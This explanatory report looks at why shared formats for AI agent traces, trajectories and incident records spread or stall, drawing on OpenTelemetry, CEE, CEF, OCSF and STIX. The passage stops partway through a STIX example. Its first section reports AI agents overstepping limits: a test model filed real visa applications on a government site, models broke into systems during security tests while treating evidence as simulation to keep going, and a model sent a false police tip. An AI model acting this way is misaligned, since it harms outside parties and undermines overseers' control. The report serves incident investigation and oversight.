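# Why shared formats for AI agent traces and incident data succeed or stall

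## What agent traces and incident records contain, and what a shared format must settle

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks. It can open web pages, run commands and edit files, and the result of each action goes back into the model before it produces the next one. The surrounding software keeps records as it runs, mostly to help engineers find faults and track costs. When an agent causes harm, or nearly does, someone may also write up the event for a database, a customer or a government.

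These records have no common format. Vendors (the companies that sell AI models, agent software or monitoring tools) store agents' steps under their own headings, and incident databases and regulators each collect different facts. With a shared format, a company could switch monitoring suppliers without losing its history, and a regulator could count similar failures across an industry. Ordinary software, computer security and medicine all have shared formats. Some spread widely, while others stalled despite well-known backers.

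### One event in three kinds of record

One episode shows how the records differ. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour seen in its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and it informed the White House and each agency concerned.

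*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a fuller account. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form there. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the applications were for nonimmigrant visas, that one was filed in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic notified officials in early October after an internal review.

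Telemetry is the data that running software emits about its own operation. For an agent, the main telemetry is the trace, a linked record of the steps in one task. Each timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, is a span. A span records its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, so a program can rebuild the order and nesting of the whole task. The trace below shows one filing, simplified to seven spans. All its values are illustrative, and the operation names come from *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft vocabulary from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software telemetry.

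| Span | Started by | Operation | Detail | Start | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | invoke_agent | form-filling agent | 14:02:00 | 75 | – |
| 2 | 1 | chat | model call | 14:02:01 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 1 | execute_tool | browser, open page | 14:02:07 | 30 | timeout |
| 4 | 1 | chat | model call | 14:02:37 | 9 | – |
| 5 | 1 | execute_tool | browser, open page | 14:02:46 | 4 | – |
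| 6 | 1 | chat | model call | 14:02:50 | 20 | – |
| 7 | 1 | execute_tool | browser, submit form | 14:03:10 | 3 | – |

An engineer can see at once that the run spent 30 of its 75 seconds waiting for a page. But the only step marked with an error is the harmless one. Span 7, the submission to a live government site, looks like any other successful tool call. The site's address appears only if the browser tool records it. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording the text of instructions and messages opt-in, so a default trace would omit the order to use a practice copy. Without that order, nothing in the trace shows that span 7 was wrong.

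The trajectory has what the trace lacks. It is the full ordered content of an agent's run: messages, tool calls, results, and the reasoning text that the model writes while working towards an answer. An excerpt from the same run, again with illustrative content, might go like this:

1. Instruction: complete the practice copy of the visa form at a test address, using the details of a made-up applicant.
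2. Tool call: open the test address. Result: no page after 30 seconds.
3. Reasoning text: the practice page is down, the department's public site has the same form, and the task can continue there.
4. Tool call: open the public site. Result: the first page of the form.
5. Tool call: submit the form with several fields empty. Result: a confirmation page.

Suppose the reasoning text at step 3 had instead described the public site as a second test copy. Every span in the trace would stay the same, but the developer would have a different problem to fix. In the original case, the model identified the site as real and carried on, which is a fault in its conduct. If it had mistaken the site for a test copy, marking the test environment more clearly might have been enough.

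Even the reasoning text does not settle such questions alone, as a separate set of Anthropic incidents showed. In July 2026 the company described three break-ins during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after its staff had reviewed the reasoning and tool calls more thoroughly, analysed the models' internal activations, and re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had acted recklessly. Such a re-run needs the exact content up to the chosen point, rather than a summary, in a form that software can load.

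A trajectory also leaves out information about an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It found that a full description may need the agent's permissions, the state of its memory, its connections to other agents, and the versions of its tools. Agents assemble tools and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. In the visa case, the messages would show which page the agent opened, but probably not why a test agent could reach the open internet. They would also stop at the confirmation page, so the information that none of the applications were processed would have to come from the department.

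The other difficulty is size. When Anthropic looked for more cases like its cybersecurity incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for a second look by a model. An outsider with a question about one kind of failure needs something much shorter. Incident records serve this purpose by giving a structured description of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The field values here are illustrative, but the dates and the outcome follow the published accounts.

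| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-2026-0114 |
| Title | Test agent filed visa applications on live government site |
| System | Claude model under evaluation |
| First and last occurrence | May 2026, August 2026 |
| Affected party notified | Early October 2026 |
| Affected party | US State Department |
| Harm | None known; no application processed |
| Severity | Low |
| Cause | Practice form failed to load; agent had live web access |
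| Corrective action | Developer narrowed web access in evaluations |

Engineers who run the system use the trace, and the people who must explain its behaviour use the trajectory. Readers of an incident record usually have access to neither. Among these readers, Hoefer names evaluators looking for behaviour to test, insurers pricing controls, and courts separating foreseeable failures from new ones. The record gives them dates, parties and consequences but not the sequence of steps, so they have to take the "cause" field on trust.

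That trust can soon become misplaced. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is a short machine-written summary of the cybersecurity break-ins. It is dated 1 September and lists three affected organisations, a period from April to July, and misconfigured test environments as the cause. Days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and added the models' own conduct to the causes. If a record has no link to the underlying trajectory and no revision history, readers cannot tell which version of events it contains.

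### The layers of a format

Syntax, which people often call the file type, is the lowest layer of a format and is easy to settle. It specifies how to arrange characters so that a program can split a record into fields. Most modern systems use JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, and few people still argue about it.

A shared format must also settle field names and their meanings. One product may label the company behind a model "vendor" and another "provider", and software that looks for one will miss the other. A schema, which lists a record's fields with their types and permitted values, solves this problem but does not settle what the names and values mean. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times sentence in which the agents "filled out" the applications, whereas in Hoefer's account the model submitted them. A field called "action"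 needs a rule on whether those are the same value. In telemetry, an agreed name with an agreed meaning is called a semantic convention.

A shared format must also settle how records are sent and linked. Traces stream continuously from a running product to a monitoring system, so they need a network protocol that can handle heavy volume and lost connections. An incident record might be sent once, through a web form or by email, perhaps with confidential attachments. Identifiers then have to show which spans belong to one task, which trajectory lies behind an incident record, and whether two databases hold the same event. Numbering conventions matter too. Anthropic numbers each block of reasoning by the action that follows it, so the reasoning for action 100 sits between actions 99 and 100. An investigator who assumed the opposite order would match every explanation to the wrong action.

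Finally, someone has to run conformance tests, which check whether a product follows the standard. A test might, for instance, put a known task through the product and compare the output with the expected record. It is easy to write tests for a record's syntax but harder to write them for its meaning, because the tester must know what actually happened.

Two records can pass the cheap kind of test and still resist comparison. Here are two made-up database entries for the visa episode:

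```
{"event": "visa forms", "date": "2026-08", "count": 1,  "severity": "low"}
{"event": "visa forms", "date": "2026-10", "count": 20, "severity": "high"}
```

Any JSON reader will accept both records, and their field names match. But the first database dates an event by its last occurrence, counts episodes, and rates severity by the harm done. The second dates an event by its disclosure, counts applications, and rates severity by the importance of the control that failed. A program that adds up the "count" column will report 21 events, although that total mixes episodes with applications. A third database might have no entry, because definitions of an incident differ. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm, while the US guidance that Hoefer describes counts an agent's breach of its operator's controls even if no outsider is harmed.

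Traces have the same problem. OpenTelemetry's conventions define a field for the type of error but predefine only a fallback value, so two compliant products can record the same failed page load differently, one as "timeout" and the other as the name of an exception from its browser library. The provider field may also name the wrong provider, because many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software cannot always detect which service is responding. An analyst who wanted the rate of timeouts by provider would first have to clean up both fields by hand.

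### Why a vendor adopts or waits

Agreeing on all these layers costs money, and much of the benefit goes to others. Two papers from 1985 still supply the basic economics. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled goods with a network effect, meaning that each user benefits more as more people use the same good. Buyers in their model choose based on how large they expect each network to be, so expectations help determine which network grows. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would raise total welfare, while small firms tend to favour it.

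In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry can stay stuck on an old standard when a better one is available. They found that it cannot if all firms want to switch and know this about each other, because the first firm switches expecting the rest to follow. But if firms are unsure how much their rivals want the change, each may be willing to follow others and unwilling to go first, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. Communication helps when the firms' preferences turn out to agree, but it can make the inertia worse when they conflict, which is a risk for standards committees.

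For agent records, a simple condition captures most of this. A vendor adopts a format when

*b* × *n* + *p* > *c* + *l* + *x*

where *n* is the number of other adopters, *b* the benefit the vendor gets from each of them, and *p* the pressure from customers or the law. When customers supply the pressure, the adoption is a case of market pull. On the cost side, *c* is the work of conversion. The second cost, *l*, is lost lock-in: a customer with three years of traces in one supplier's private format will hesitate to leave, and a common format removes that hesitation.

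The last cost, *x*, is exposure, which has no counterpart in the 1985 models. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay. A shared record with separate fields for the times of occurrence, detection and notification would let anyone calculate that delay for every event and vendor.

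In a hypothetical market of five identical vendors, each gains $200,000 a year from every other vendor that adopts the shared format, and customer pressure is worth another $100,000. Adopting costs each vendor $600,000 a year: $300,000 for conversion, $200,000 in lost lock-in and $100,000 from exposure.

| Other adopters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from adopting | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

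Each vendor gains 3 if all five adopt the shared format, but loses 5 if it adopts alone. Suppose each must decide without seeing what the others do, and thinks each rival will adopt with probability *q*. Its expected gain is 8*q* − 5, so it adopts only if *q* is above 62.5%. If every vendor's estimate is slightly below that, none adopts, which confirms their doubts about each other.

Several changes could lead vendors to adopt the format. A legal duty or a large customer that raised *p* from 1 to more than 6 would make adoption worthwhile even for a vendor acting alone. If four vendors committed together, they would gain at once, and the fifth would then follow. A free conversion tool that cut *c* from 3 to 1 would reduce the number of vendors that must commit together from four to three.

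If one of the five vendors is dominant and its lock-in is worth 6 instead of 2, it loses 1 by adopting even when everyone else adopts, so it stays out, like Katz and Shapiro's large firm. The other four can still gain 1 each, but only if all of them adopt.

The condition also suggests that shared formats for traces and incident records will spread for different reasons. A monitoring company benefits directly when more agent software emits traces it can read, so *b* is substantial. A model developer seems to gain little when a rival files incident records in the same layout, since most of that benefit goes to regulators, insurers and researchers. With *b* close to zero, the number of adopters hardly matters, and *p* has to outweigh the costs almost on its own.

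### Four tests of success

The first test of a format is whether products in ordinary use emit it, preferably by default. A specification fails this test if it has many corporate signatories but their products don't emit it, so announcements of support are a poor measure of success.

The second is whether the records are comparable, so that an analyst can merge data from two vendors without studying each one's logging conventions. A law can require systems to produce records without making those records comparable. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events throughout their lifetime and the logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. Two companies could therefore comply fully and produce logs with almost nothing in common.

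Third, someone has to use the records. For incident data, that means someone outside the company that wrote them, such as an investigator who traces a fault, an insurer that changes a premium, or a regulator that orders a correction. Using the records also improves their quality, because errors in a field nobody reads can persist for years.

The fourth test is whether the arrangement lasts. Versions change, sponsors lose interest, and a government can withdraw a reporting duty that an earlier one imposed. Members of the body that maintains the format may also steer or delay the standard for their own benefit (consortium capture). A format that depends on one company's engineers or one official's enthusiasm can pass the other three tests and still disappear within a few years.

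## OpenTelemetry: how rival software-tracing projects became one standard

Tracing began in large web services, long before AI agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) uses a Google search as its example. One program sends the query to hundreds of others that each search part of the index, while further programs check the spelling or look for adverts and images. If the results page is slow, the total time doesn't show which program held it up. Different teams maintain the programs and change them from week to week, so no engineer knows them all.

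Dapper, Google's internal tracing system, attached an identifier to each request, and every program that handled the request included the identifier in its calls to other programs. Each program logged its work in records called spans, so engineers could collect all the spans with one identifier and reconstruct the request. This took little code because nearly all of Google's programs communicated through one shared framework. The core of Dapper was under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java, and only 73 applications out of thousands needed extra work by hand.

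Few other companies had that uniformity. A typical firm builds its services from web frameworks, database clients and message queues written by different authors. Each piece needs instrumentation, the code that makes a program emit telemetry. One piece without it can break the trace by failing to pass on the identifier.

Monitoring vendors filled the gap with their own instrumentation, shipped as ready-made programs that customers installed next to their software. These programs are also called "agents", though they involve no AI. Every vendor had its own libraries and data format. According to OpenTelemetry, a customer who wanted to switch vendors had to replace the old vendor's libraries in its code with the new vendor's. For a company with 200 services, that could mean editing, testing and releasing all 200.

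### Two neutral standards and a merger

Ben Sigelman, one of Dapper's builders, moved on to the monitoring company Lightstep and co-created OpenTracing, a shared programming interface (API) with agreed commands for tasks such as starting and finishing a span. A library author wrote the commands into the code once. OpenTracing recorded nothing itself, so whoever ran the software chose a tracing system to carry them out. Sigelman (2016) expected each library with the commands built in to make OpenTracing more useful to application developers and vendors, whose interest would give other library authors a reason to add the commands too.

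OpenCensus, which started at Google, supplied working code. Google described it as a set of libraries for different programming languages that collect traces and metrics (measurements such as requests per second) and export them to a choice of monitoring systems. Google's *OpenTelemetry* (2019) names Microsoft, Dynatrace, Omnition and Postmates alongside Google as major investors in OpenCensus.

OpenTracing committed a library author to less, but it produced no data until someone installed a tracing system behind it. OpenCensus could produce data sooner, but it came with its own implementation. Either would have been a reasonable choice on its own. But if a web framework used OpenTracing and a database client used OpenCensus, a company that relied on both libraries would have to run two systems, and its traces might stop where one met the other. Library authors could do twice the work to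 support both projects, or wait for a winner.

Many developers put off choosing between OpenCensus and OpenTracing. Sigelman told The Register (*Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?*, 2019) that some found the choice too confusing and adopted neither. In *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry (So Far)*, Sigelman and McLean (2019) wrote that the biggest problem with either project was "the fact that there were two of them". The delay fits Farrell and Saloner's concept of excess inertia well, and it happened even though neither project tied its users to a single monitoring product.

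In spring 2019, the leaders of both projects agreed to merge them, with help from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects for cloud software. OpenTracing had belonged to the CNCF since 2016. The first committees of the new project, OpenTelemetry, drew their members from Google, Lightstep, Microsoft and Uber. The members had many ideas for a new design but set them aside because they saw consolidation as the main benefit. Software bridges would keep code written for either old project working. The leaders also promised to freeze both projects by the end of 2019 and support them for two more years. Without the freeze, the merger could easily have left the industry with three standards.

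The merger ran years behind schedule. Flanders's *OpenTelemetry Overview & Backwards Compatibility of OpenTracing + OpenCensus* gave September 2019 as the target for matching the old projects' features in the major languages, and November 2019 for closing those projects. The maintainers archived OpenTracing in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023. Even when OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* announced that the new code had caught up in seven languages, the Go and PHP versions still lacked some stable releases. The bridges probably saved the merger, because users could keep using the old projects until the replacement was ready.

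### The parts, and one header followed across services

Suppose a shop's checkout service uses a web framework that contains calls to OpenTelemetry's API. These calls do nothing on their own, so the framework's author can include them without forcing a monitoring system on anyone. The shop's engineers then install the SDK, which implements the API. It creates the spans, selects which to keep and sends them out. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* forbids instrumentation authors from referring to the SDK directly. Separating the API from the SDK preserves OpenTracing's thin interface for library authors and gives application owners working code, as OpenCensus did.

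If a library doesn't call the OpenTelemetry API, a separate instrumentation library can wrap it and add the calls. Semantic conventions set the names that spans use to describe operations such as web requests, and they include draft fields for AI agents.

The service sends its spans in the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP). OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* covers how to encode the data, transport it and confirm its delivery. The spans usually go first to the Collector, which OpenTelemetry's *Components* describes as a vendor-agnostic proxy. The Collector accepts OTLP as well as older and proprietary formats, can filter out personal information, and can send copies to several monitoring systems at once. The shop can try a new supplier by adding a destination to the Collector's settings, without changing its services. OpenTelemetry's designers intentionally left storage and display to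 other tools.

None of this would link the checkout's spans to the payment service's spans unless the two services shared an identifier. Vendors used to pass identifiers in headers of their own design (a header is a labelled line that travels with a web request), and a rival's software could not read them. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the web's main standards body, replaced them with one common header. Its editors came mostly from Microsoft, Google and Dynatrace, and W3C had first approved it in February 2020. Here is its own example:

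```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The value has 55 characters, in four fields separated by dashes.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | Version of the header format |
| trace-id | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | Identifier of the whole trace, shared by every service that takes part in it |
| parent-id | b7ad6b7169203331 | Identifier of the call that the sender is making |
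| trace-flags | 01 | Options; 01 means that the sender may have recorded this request |

In the W3C's example the two services use competing vendors, which it names Congo and Rojo. Let the checkout service use Congo. It sends the header above, plus a second header, *tracestate*, for data that only Congo needs to understand:

```
tracestate: congo=t61rcWkgMzE
```

The payment service uses Rojo. Its software reads the first header, files its own spans under the same trace-id, and records b7ad6b7169203331 as their parent. If the payment service then calls a third service, such as a fraud check, it sends this:

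```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
tracestate: rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE
```

The trace-id is the same, but the parent-id now identifies the payment service's own call. Rojo has added its entry to the left of Congo's entry, which is unchanged. Congo and Rojo may keep their spans in separate databases, but anyone with access to both can join the spans on the trace-id.

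The rules require little of each vendor. Software that receives a traceparent header must send one on with its outgoing requests, but it may change the value. It may even start a new trace, for example when a request enters a protected network whose operator does not trust outside identifiers. A vendor can therefore comply and still break the link to a rival's trace. Vendors may also put almost anything in their own tracestate entries. W3C did not specify which requests to record, because vendors had no agreed method, and the flag in the last field is only advisory. This can leave large gaps in the traces. If Congo and Rojo each kept a random 1 in 100 requests independently, only 1 in 10,000 requests would have both halves of its trace. If Rojo followed Congo's flag, every request that Congo kept would have a complete trace.

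### Who paid, and who gained

Writing instrumentation takes a lot of work because there are many popular libraries and they keep changing. As Sigelman put it in 2016, vendors "can't instrument the world N times over". If, hypothetically, ten vendors each supported 200 libraries, and each library took two engineer-weeks a year to keep up with, each vendor would spend 400 engineer-weeks a year. If they instead split the work on shared instrumentation evenly, and each spent another 50 engineer-weeks a year connecting its product to the common format, each would spend 90.

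| Engineer-weeks a year | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten vendors | 400 | 90 |
| All ten together | 4,000 | 900 |
| A newcomer that contributes nothing | 400 | 50 |

In the adoption condition from the previous section, *c* stood for the work of conversion. Here *c* is negative, because a vendor that adopts the format saves 310 weeks of work a year. OpenTelemetry made this saving possible by including code that replaced work vendors were already paying for. A written specification alone would have added to that work.

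The bottom row of the table shows why large vendors had reason to hesitate. Their stock of instrumentation had kept competitors out, and sharing it cuts a newcomer's work from 400 weeks to 50. Smaller firms such as Lightstep and Honeycomb were enthusiastic for the same reason, because they could now sell to customers whose software already emitted usable data. Cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft, by contrast, earn money when customers run complicated software on their machines, and good monitoring makes that easier whoever sells it. They probably had little to lose from the end of other companies' lock-in.

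Large vendors also gave up less than is usually thought. Dynatrace, which sells a broad monitoring platform, announced that it would treat OpenTelemetry as an additional data source that extended its own coverage, and it promoted its analytics as the reason to send it that data. Dynatrace kept its own data collection, though this was no longer the only way to get data into its product.

Vendors now compete on what happens to data after it is collected. Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026) lists storage, dashboards, alerts, query tools and analysis as the parts that cloud providers and monitoring vendors still supply. OpenTelemetry therefore reduced lock-in without ending it. A company that changes supplier keeps its instrumentation but may still have to rebuild years of dashboards and alert rules.

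Vendors did most of the work under pressure from customers, though no law required it. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that many of its maintainers work for companies with a commercial interest in the project, and that some employers pay them to improve particular parts. It asks maintainers to put the project's interests first and to make clear which role they are speaking in.

OpenTelemetry's charter limits any one company to two seats on its nine-member Governance Committee, which contributors elect for staggered two-year terms. If a merger or job change breaks that limit, members must resign within 28 days, or the company loses all its seats. Candidates may not campaign with their employer's brand. Because of the two-seat limit, a simple majority of five requires members from at least three companies, and changing the charter takes seven votes, which requires at least four companies. OpenTelemetry's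 *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results* (2025) reports that 273 of 702 eligible contributors cast ballots in the latest election.

But the elected committee does not control the technical work. As OpenTelemetry explained in an early post, working groups govern themselves, and their maintainers make the final technical decisions. A separate Technical Committee, whose members serve indefinitely, keeps the groups consistent with each other. A company that wanted to steer the standard quietly would therefore do better to employ the maintainers of one important component than to win an election. The best protection may be the open code, which lets dissatisfied members copy the project and leave, as the charter recognises.

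### Adoption and objections

OpenTelemetry entered the CNCF's first stage, the sandbox, in May 2019. It moved to the second stage, incubation, in August 2021, according to CNCF's *Project Journey Report*. It reached the highest stage, graduation, on 21 May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies since the project began. Of the foundation's about 240 projects, only Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, is more actively developed.

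In the year before graduation, developers and their automated systems downloaded the JavaScript API package more than 1.36 billion times and the Python one more than 1.3 billion times. These counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because build systems download the same package repeatedly and other packages pull it in. The list of named users is better evidence, and includes Bloomberg, Capital One, eBay and Anthropic. Amazon also uses OpenTelemetry in its service for running AI agents. A maintainer of the project's end-user group wrote that 25% of organisations still don't use it, but did so in a celebratory post and gave no source.

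Engineers complain most about complexity. On an engineering blog, Duggan tried to work out what stability each part of OpenTelemetry promises. The API, the SDK, the add-on packages, the protocol and the Collector's components each had their own arrangements, and Duggan could not tell how these fitted together or how long a proposal takes to become part of the specification. The project says it keeps the parts separate so that users can adopt one without the rest. It is also working to simplify installation, including through tools that add tracing without changes to a program's code.

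The slow pace has delayed adoption at some businesses. Dash0, a monitoring company that builds on OpenTelemetry, reports that many semantic conventions have yet to reach version 1.0, and that some large companies forbid beta software, however well it works. OpenTelemetry's maintainers reply that they must keep the API stable because so many libraries depend on it, and that they add new concepts only when a broad range of users needs them. This caution has probably encouraged library authors to adopt OpenTelemetry, since they would otherwise have to rewrite their instrumentation with each release.

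Vendors can also extend the standard in ways that make customers partly dependent on them again. OpenTelemetry lets anyone publish a customised version of the SDK or the Collector, and a customer that relies on one vendor's additions may find it hard to leave. The maintainers defend this flexibility as a way to reach systems that do not yet accept OTLP. They also offer Weaver, a tool that companies can use to define and enforce their own schemas.

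Support remains uneven across products as well as languages. A product can accept OTLP and pass on the W3C header correctly but still fill its spans with private field names that no other vendor's dashboard recognises. For graduation, the foundation reviewed the project's governance, security, documentation and production use, but it did not test products advertised as supporting OpenTelemetry.

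## Security logs and threat reports: CEE, OCSF and STIX

Before OpenTelemetry gave vendors working code, security specialists had tried to standardise their logs mainly through written specifications. Logs are lists of events that devices and programs record as they run, such as logins, blocked connections and changed files. After a break-in, investigators reconstruct the intruder's route from the logs of many products, so large companies buy log-management software that can search them all together.

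In 2007 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started Common Event Expression (CEE) to give these logs a common language. MITRE's *CEE Overview* describes customers coping with hundreds of formats, in which a network address might appear as "ip", "ip_address" or "ipaddress". Makers of log-management software had to write an adaptor for most of these formats, which left them less time for analysis tools.

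### CEE and the vendor formats

CEE had four parts, according to MITRE's *Common Event Expression Architecture Overview* (2011). A dictionary defined the names and types of fields, and came with a list of tags for classifying events. A syntax specified how to write records in JSON or XML. Transport rules covered secure delivery. Recommendations would list which events to log and which fields each event needed.

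NXLog's *Common Event Expression (CEE)*, from the manual of a log-collection product, has a sample record, shortened here:

```
Dec 20 12:42:20 syslog-relay serveapp[1335]: @cee: {"appname":"serveapp",
"time":"2011-12-20T12:38:05.123456-05:00","action":"login",
"object":"account","status":"success"}
```

Everything before "@cee" is ordinary syslog, a plain-text way of sending logs that dates from the 1980s, so a CEE record could travel through equipment that didn't support CEE. The three tags at the end show that someone logged in to an account successfully, but not who. The recommendations were meant to prevent such gaps by making some fields mandatory for each kind of event. In August 2012 MITRE acknowledged that CEE did not yet fully support this, and that the idea of an "event class" with fixed reporting rules was still undeveloped.

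MITRE wanted almost everyone who made or used logs to adopt CEE. MITRE defined six roles, including products that write records, products that read them, and translators that convert other formats. A firewall maker could choose to support only the first. But MITRE put off the conformance requirements until the specifications were final, and in 2012 it was still promising a validation programme, so vendors that adopted CEE early had no test result to show their customers.

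Work on CEE was also slow. In August 2010 Anton Chuvakin, a CEE contributor, reposted an update that opened with an assurance that the project was not dead. When a draft of the architecture came out, he wrote that it had taken nearly five years. In 2013 the US government organisation funding the project moved its money to other priorities. MITRE stopped all work on CEE, did not expect the funding to return, and offered the specifications to anyone willing to continue the work. The offer was still open in November 2014, according to MITRE's archived site, *Common Event Expression*.

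Vendors had good reasons to wait. Dark Reading's *Do we need logging standards* (2012), by the analyst Andrew Hay, lists earlier official formats that had failed, including one that almost nobody adopted and one that MITRE itself cancelled. Hay warned developers that choosing a format nobody else used could shut their product out of customers' monitoring systems. In the adoption condition from the first section, *n* was close to zero and neither customers nor laws added much *p*, while each vendor would have had to pay for conversion immediately.

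Companies that sold log-management software filled the gap with formats of their own. ArcSight's Common Event Format (CEF) is a good example:

```
CEF:0|Security|threatmanager|1.0|100|worm successfully stopped|10|src=10.0.0.1 dst=2.1.2.2 spt=1232
```

The vertical bars separate the format's version, the vendor, the product, the product's version, a code for the type of event, a readable name and a severity from 0 to 10. Optional details follow, which in this example are the source address, destination address and source port. CEF usually travels inside syslog too.

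CEF standardises much less meaning than CEE was meant to. The vendor chooses the event code, so "100" could mean a stopped worm in one product and a failed login in another. No central authority manages the vendor and product names. But a security vendor that adopted CEF could sell more easily to companies that already used ArcSight. According to Micro Focus' *What is CEF?*, ArcSight developed the format so that other companies' products could connect quickly to its own. Micro Focus, a later owner of ArcSight, ran a certification programme that gave vendors marketing help and a hosted ArcSight system for testing. One popular product therefore gave CEF the customer pressure and conformance test that CEE lacked.

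Other companies' tools can also read CEF. Elastic's *cef*, for example, documents a community-maintained plugin for Elastic's log software. But IBM, Cisco and Q1 Labs had each promoted a different format by 2012, so the industry ended up with several partial standards, each controlled by one vendor.

### OCSF: event classes and a large customer

In August 2022, another group of companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). Splunk's *Cybersecurity and Technology Industry Leaders Launch Open Source Project* (2022) credits the idea to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the log-management company Splunk, who built on a schema from Symantec. The 15 other initial members included Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM Security, Okta and Palo Alto Networks. Most sold security products, and the largest also had to protect their own huge systems. Splunk had backed the same idea years earlier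 in *Common Event Expression*, a post supporting MITRE's project.

Here is the login from the CEE example as an OCSF record, with a made-up user and vendor:

```
{
  "category_uid": 3, "class_uid": 3002, "activity_id": 1, "type_uid": 300201,
  "time": 1324402685123, "severity_id": 1, "status_id": 1,
  "user": {"name": "jsmith"},
  "service": {"name": "serveapp"},
  "metadata": {"version": "1.8.0", "product": {"name": "serveapp", "vendor_name": "Example Co"}}
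}
```

OCSF has the event classes that CEE never finished. For example, category 3 covers identity and access, class 3002 within it covers authentication, and activity 1 in that class is a logon. An event's type number combines its class and activity numbers. Each class has its own list of required and optional fields. The authentication class requires a user, so a program can reject a login record without one.

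Profiles add the same group of fields to many classes, and extensions let vendors add their own fields. Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, has a profile for AI operations that records the model, the roles in a conversation and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The schema specifies only what a record contains, so a company can store the records as JSON or in a compact format designed for large databases.

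Splunk's *OCSF Celebrates First Anniversary* (2023) counted 435 contributors to OCSF from 145 organisations when version 1 came out, and AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* counted over 1,280 from 200 organisations in 2026. These totals don't measure how many products emit OCSF records by default. AWS also writes that connecting a new log source can now take hours instead of weeks, but it gave no measurements and sells services built on OCSF.

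A better sign of adoption is a product that depends on the format. AWS built Amazon Security Lake, a service that gathers a customer's security logs in one place, on OCSF, and Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Gains Momentum* calls it the first service based on the format. Security vendors whose customers use Security Lake have a direct reason to support OCSF, much as vendors adopted CEF to reach ArcSight's customers. MITRE had no such product to draw vendors to CEE. OCSF's sponsors could also expect the format to save them work, whereas CEE's sponsor was a government body that could move its budget elsewhere.

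OCSF also depends less on the companies that produce logs. *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework* calls for data engineers to map existing logs to the schema, so a customer can start before all its suppliers have changed their products. CEE's translators could have done similar work, but a company had little reason to pay for translation when no major product used the result.

A steering committee and a group of maintainers run OCSF, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2024. The project said its development would not change, because its governance already fitted the foundation's rules. The founding companies therefore probably kept most of their influence, though others can leave and take a copy of the schema with them, as they can with OpenTelemetry. AWS reports that member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, backed OCSF in December 2025,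 with ratification as an international standard planned for June 2026. That could bring in government buyers.

Customer demand did not lead vendors to agree on a single standard. Cribl's *Three New Standards Compound Security Engineering Challenges* cites a survey in which 77% of security professionals wanted vendors to support open standards. But a rival alliance led by the security company Exabeam announced its own common model at the same conference where OCSF launched.

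### STIX and TAXII: describing threats for other people

Most security logs stay inside the company that produced them. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a format for sharing information about attackers between organisations: the addresses they use, their malware, their methods and their campaigns. Its companion, TAXII, carries the data. MITRE and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed both in 2012. In 2015 MITRE transferred them to OASIS, an industry standards body, which ended their dependence on one government sponsor.

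The basic STIX object for automatic defence is the indicator, a pattern that suggests malicious activity. All the values here are made up:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f2a8c1e-5b7d-4e90-9a46-c81d27e05f63",
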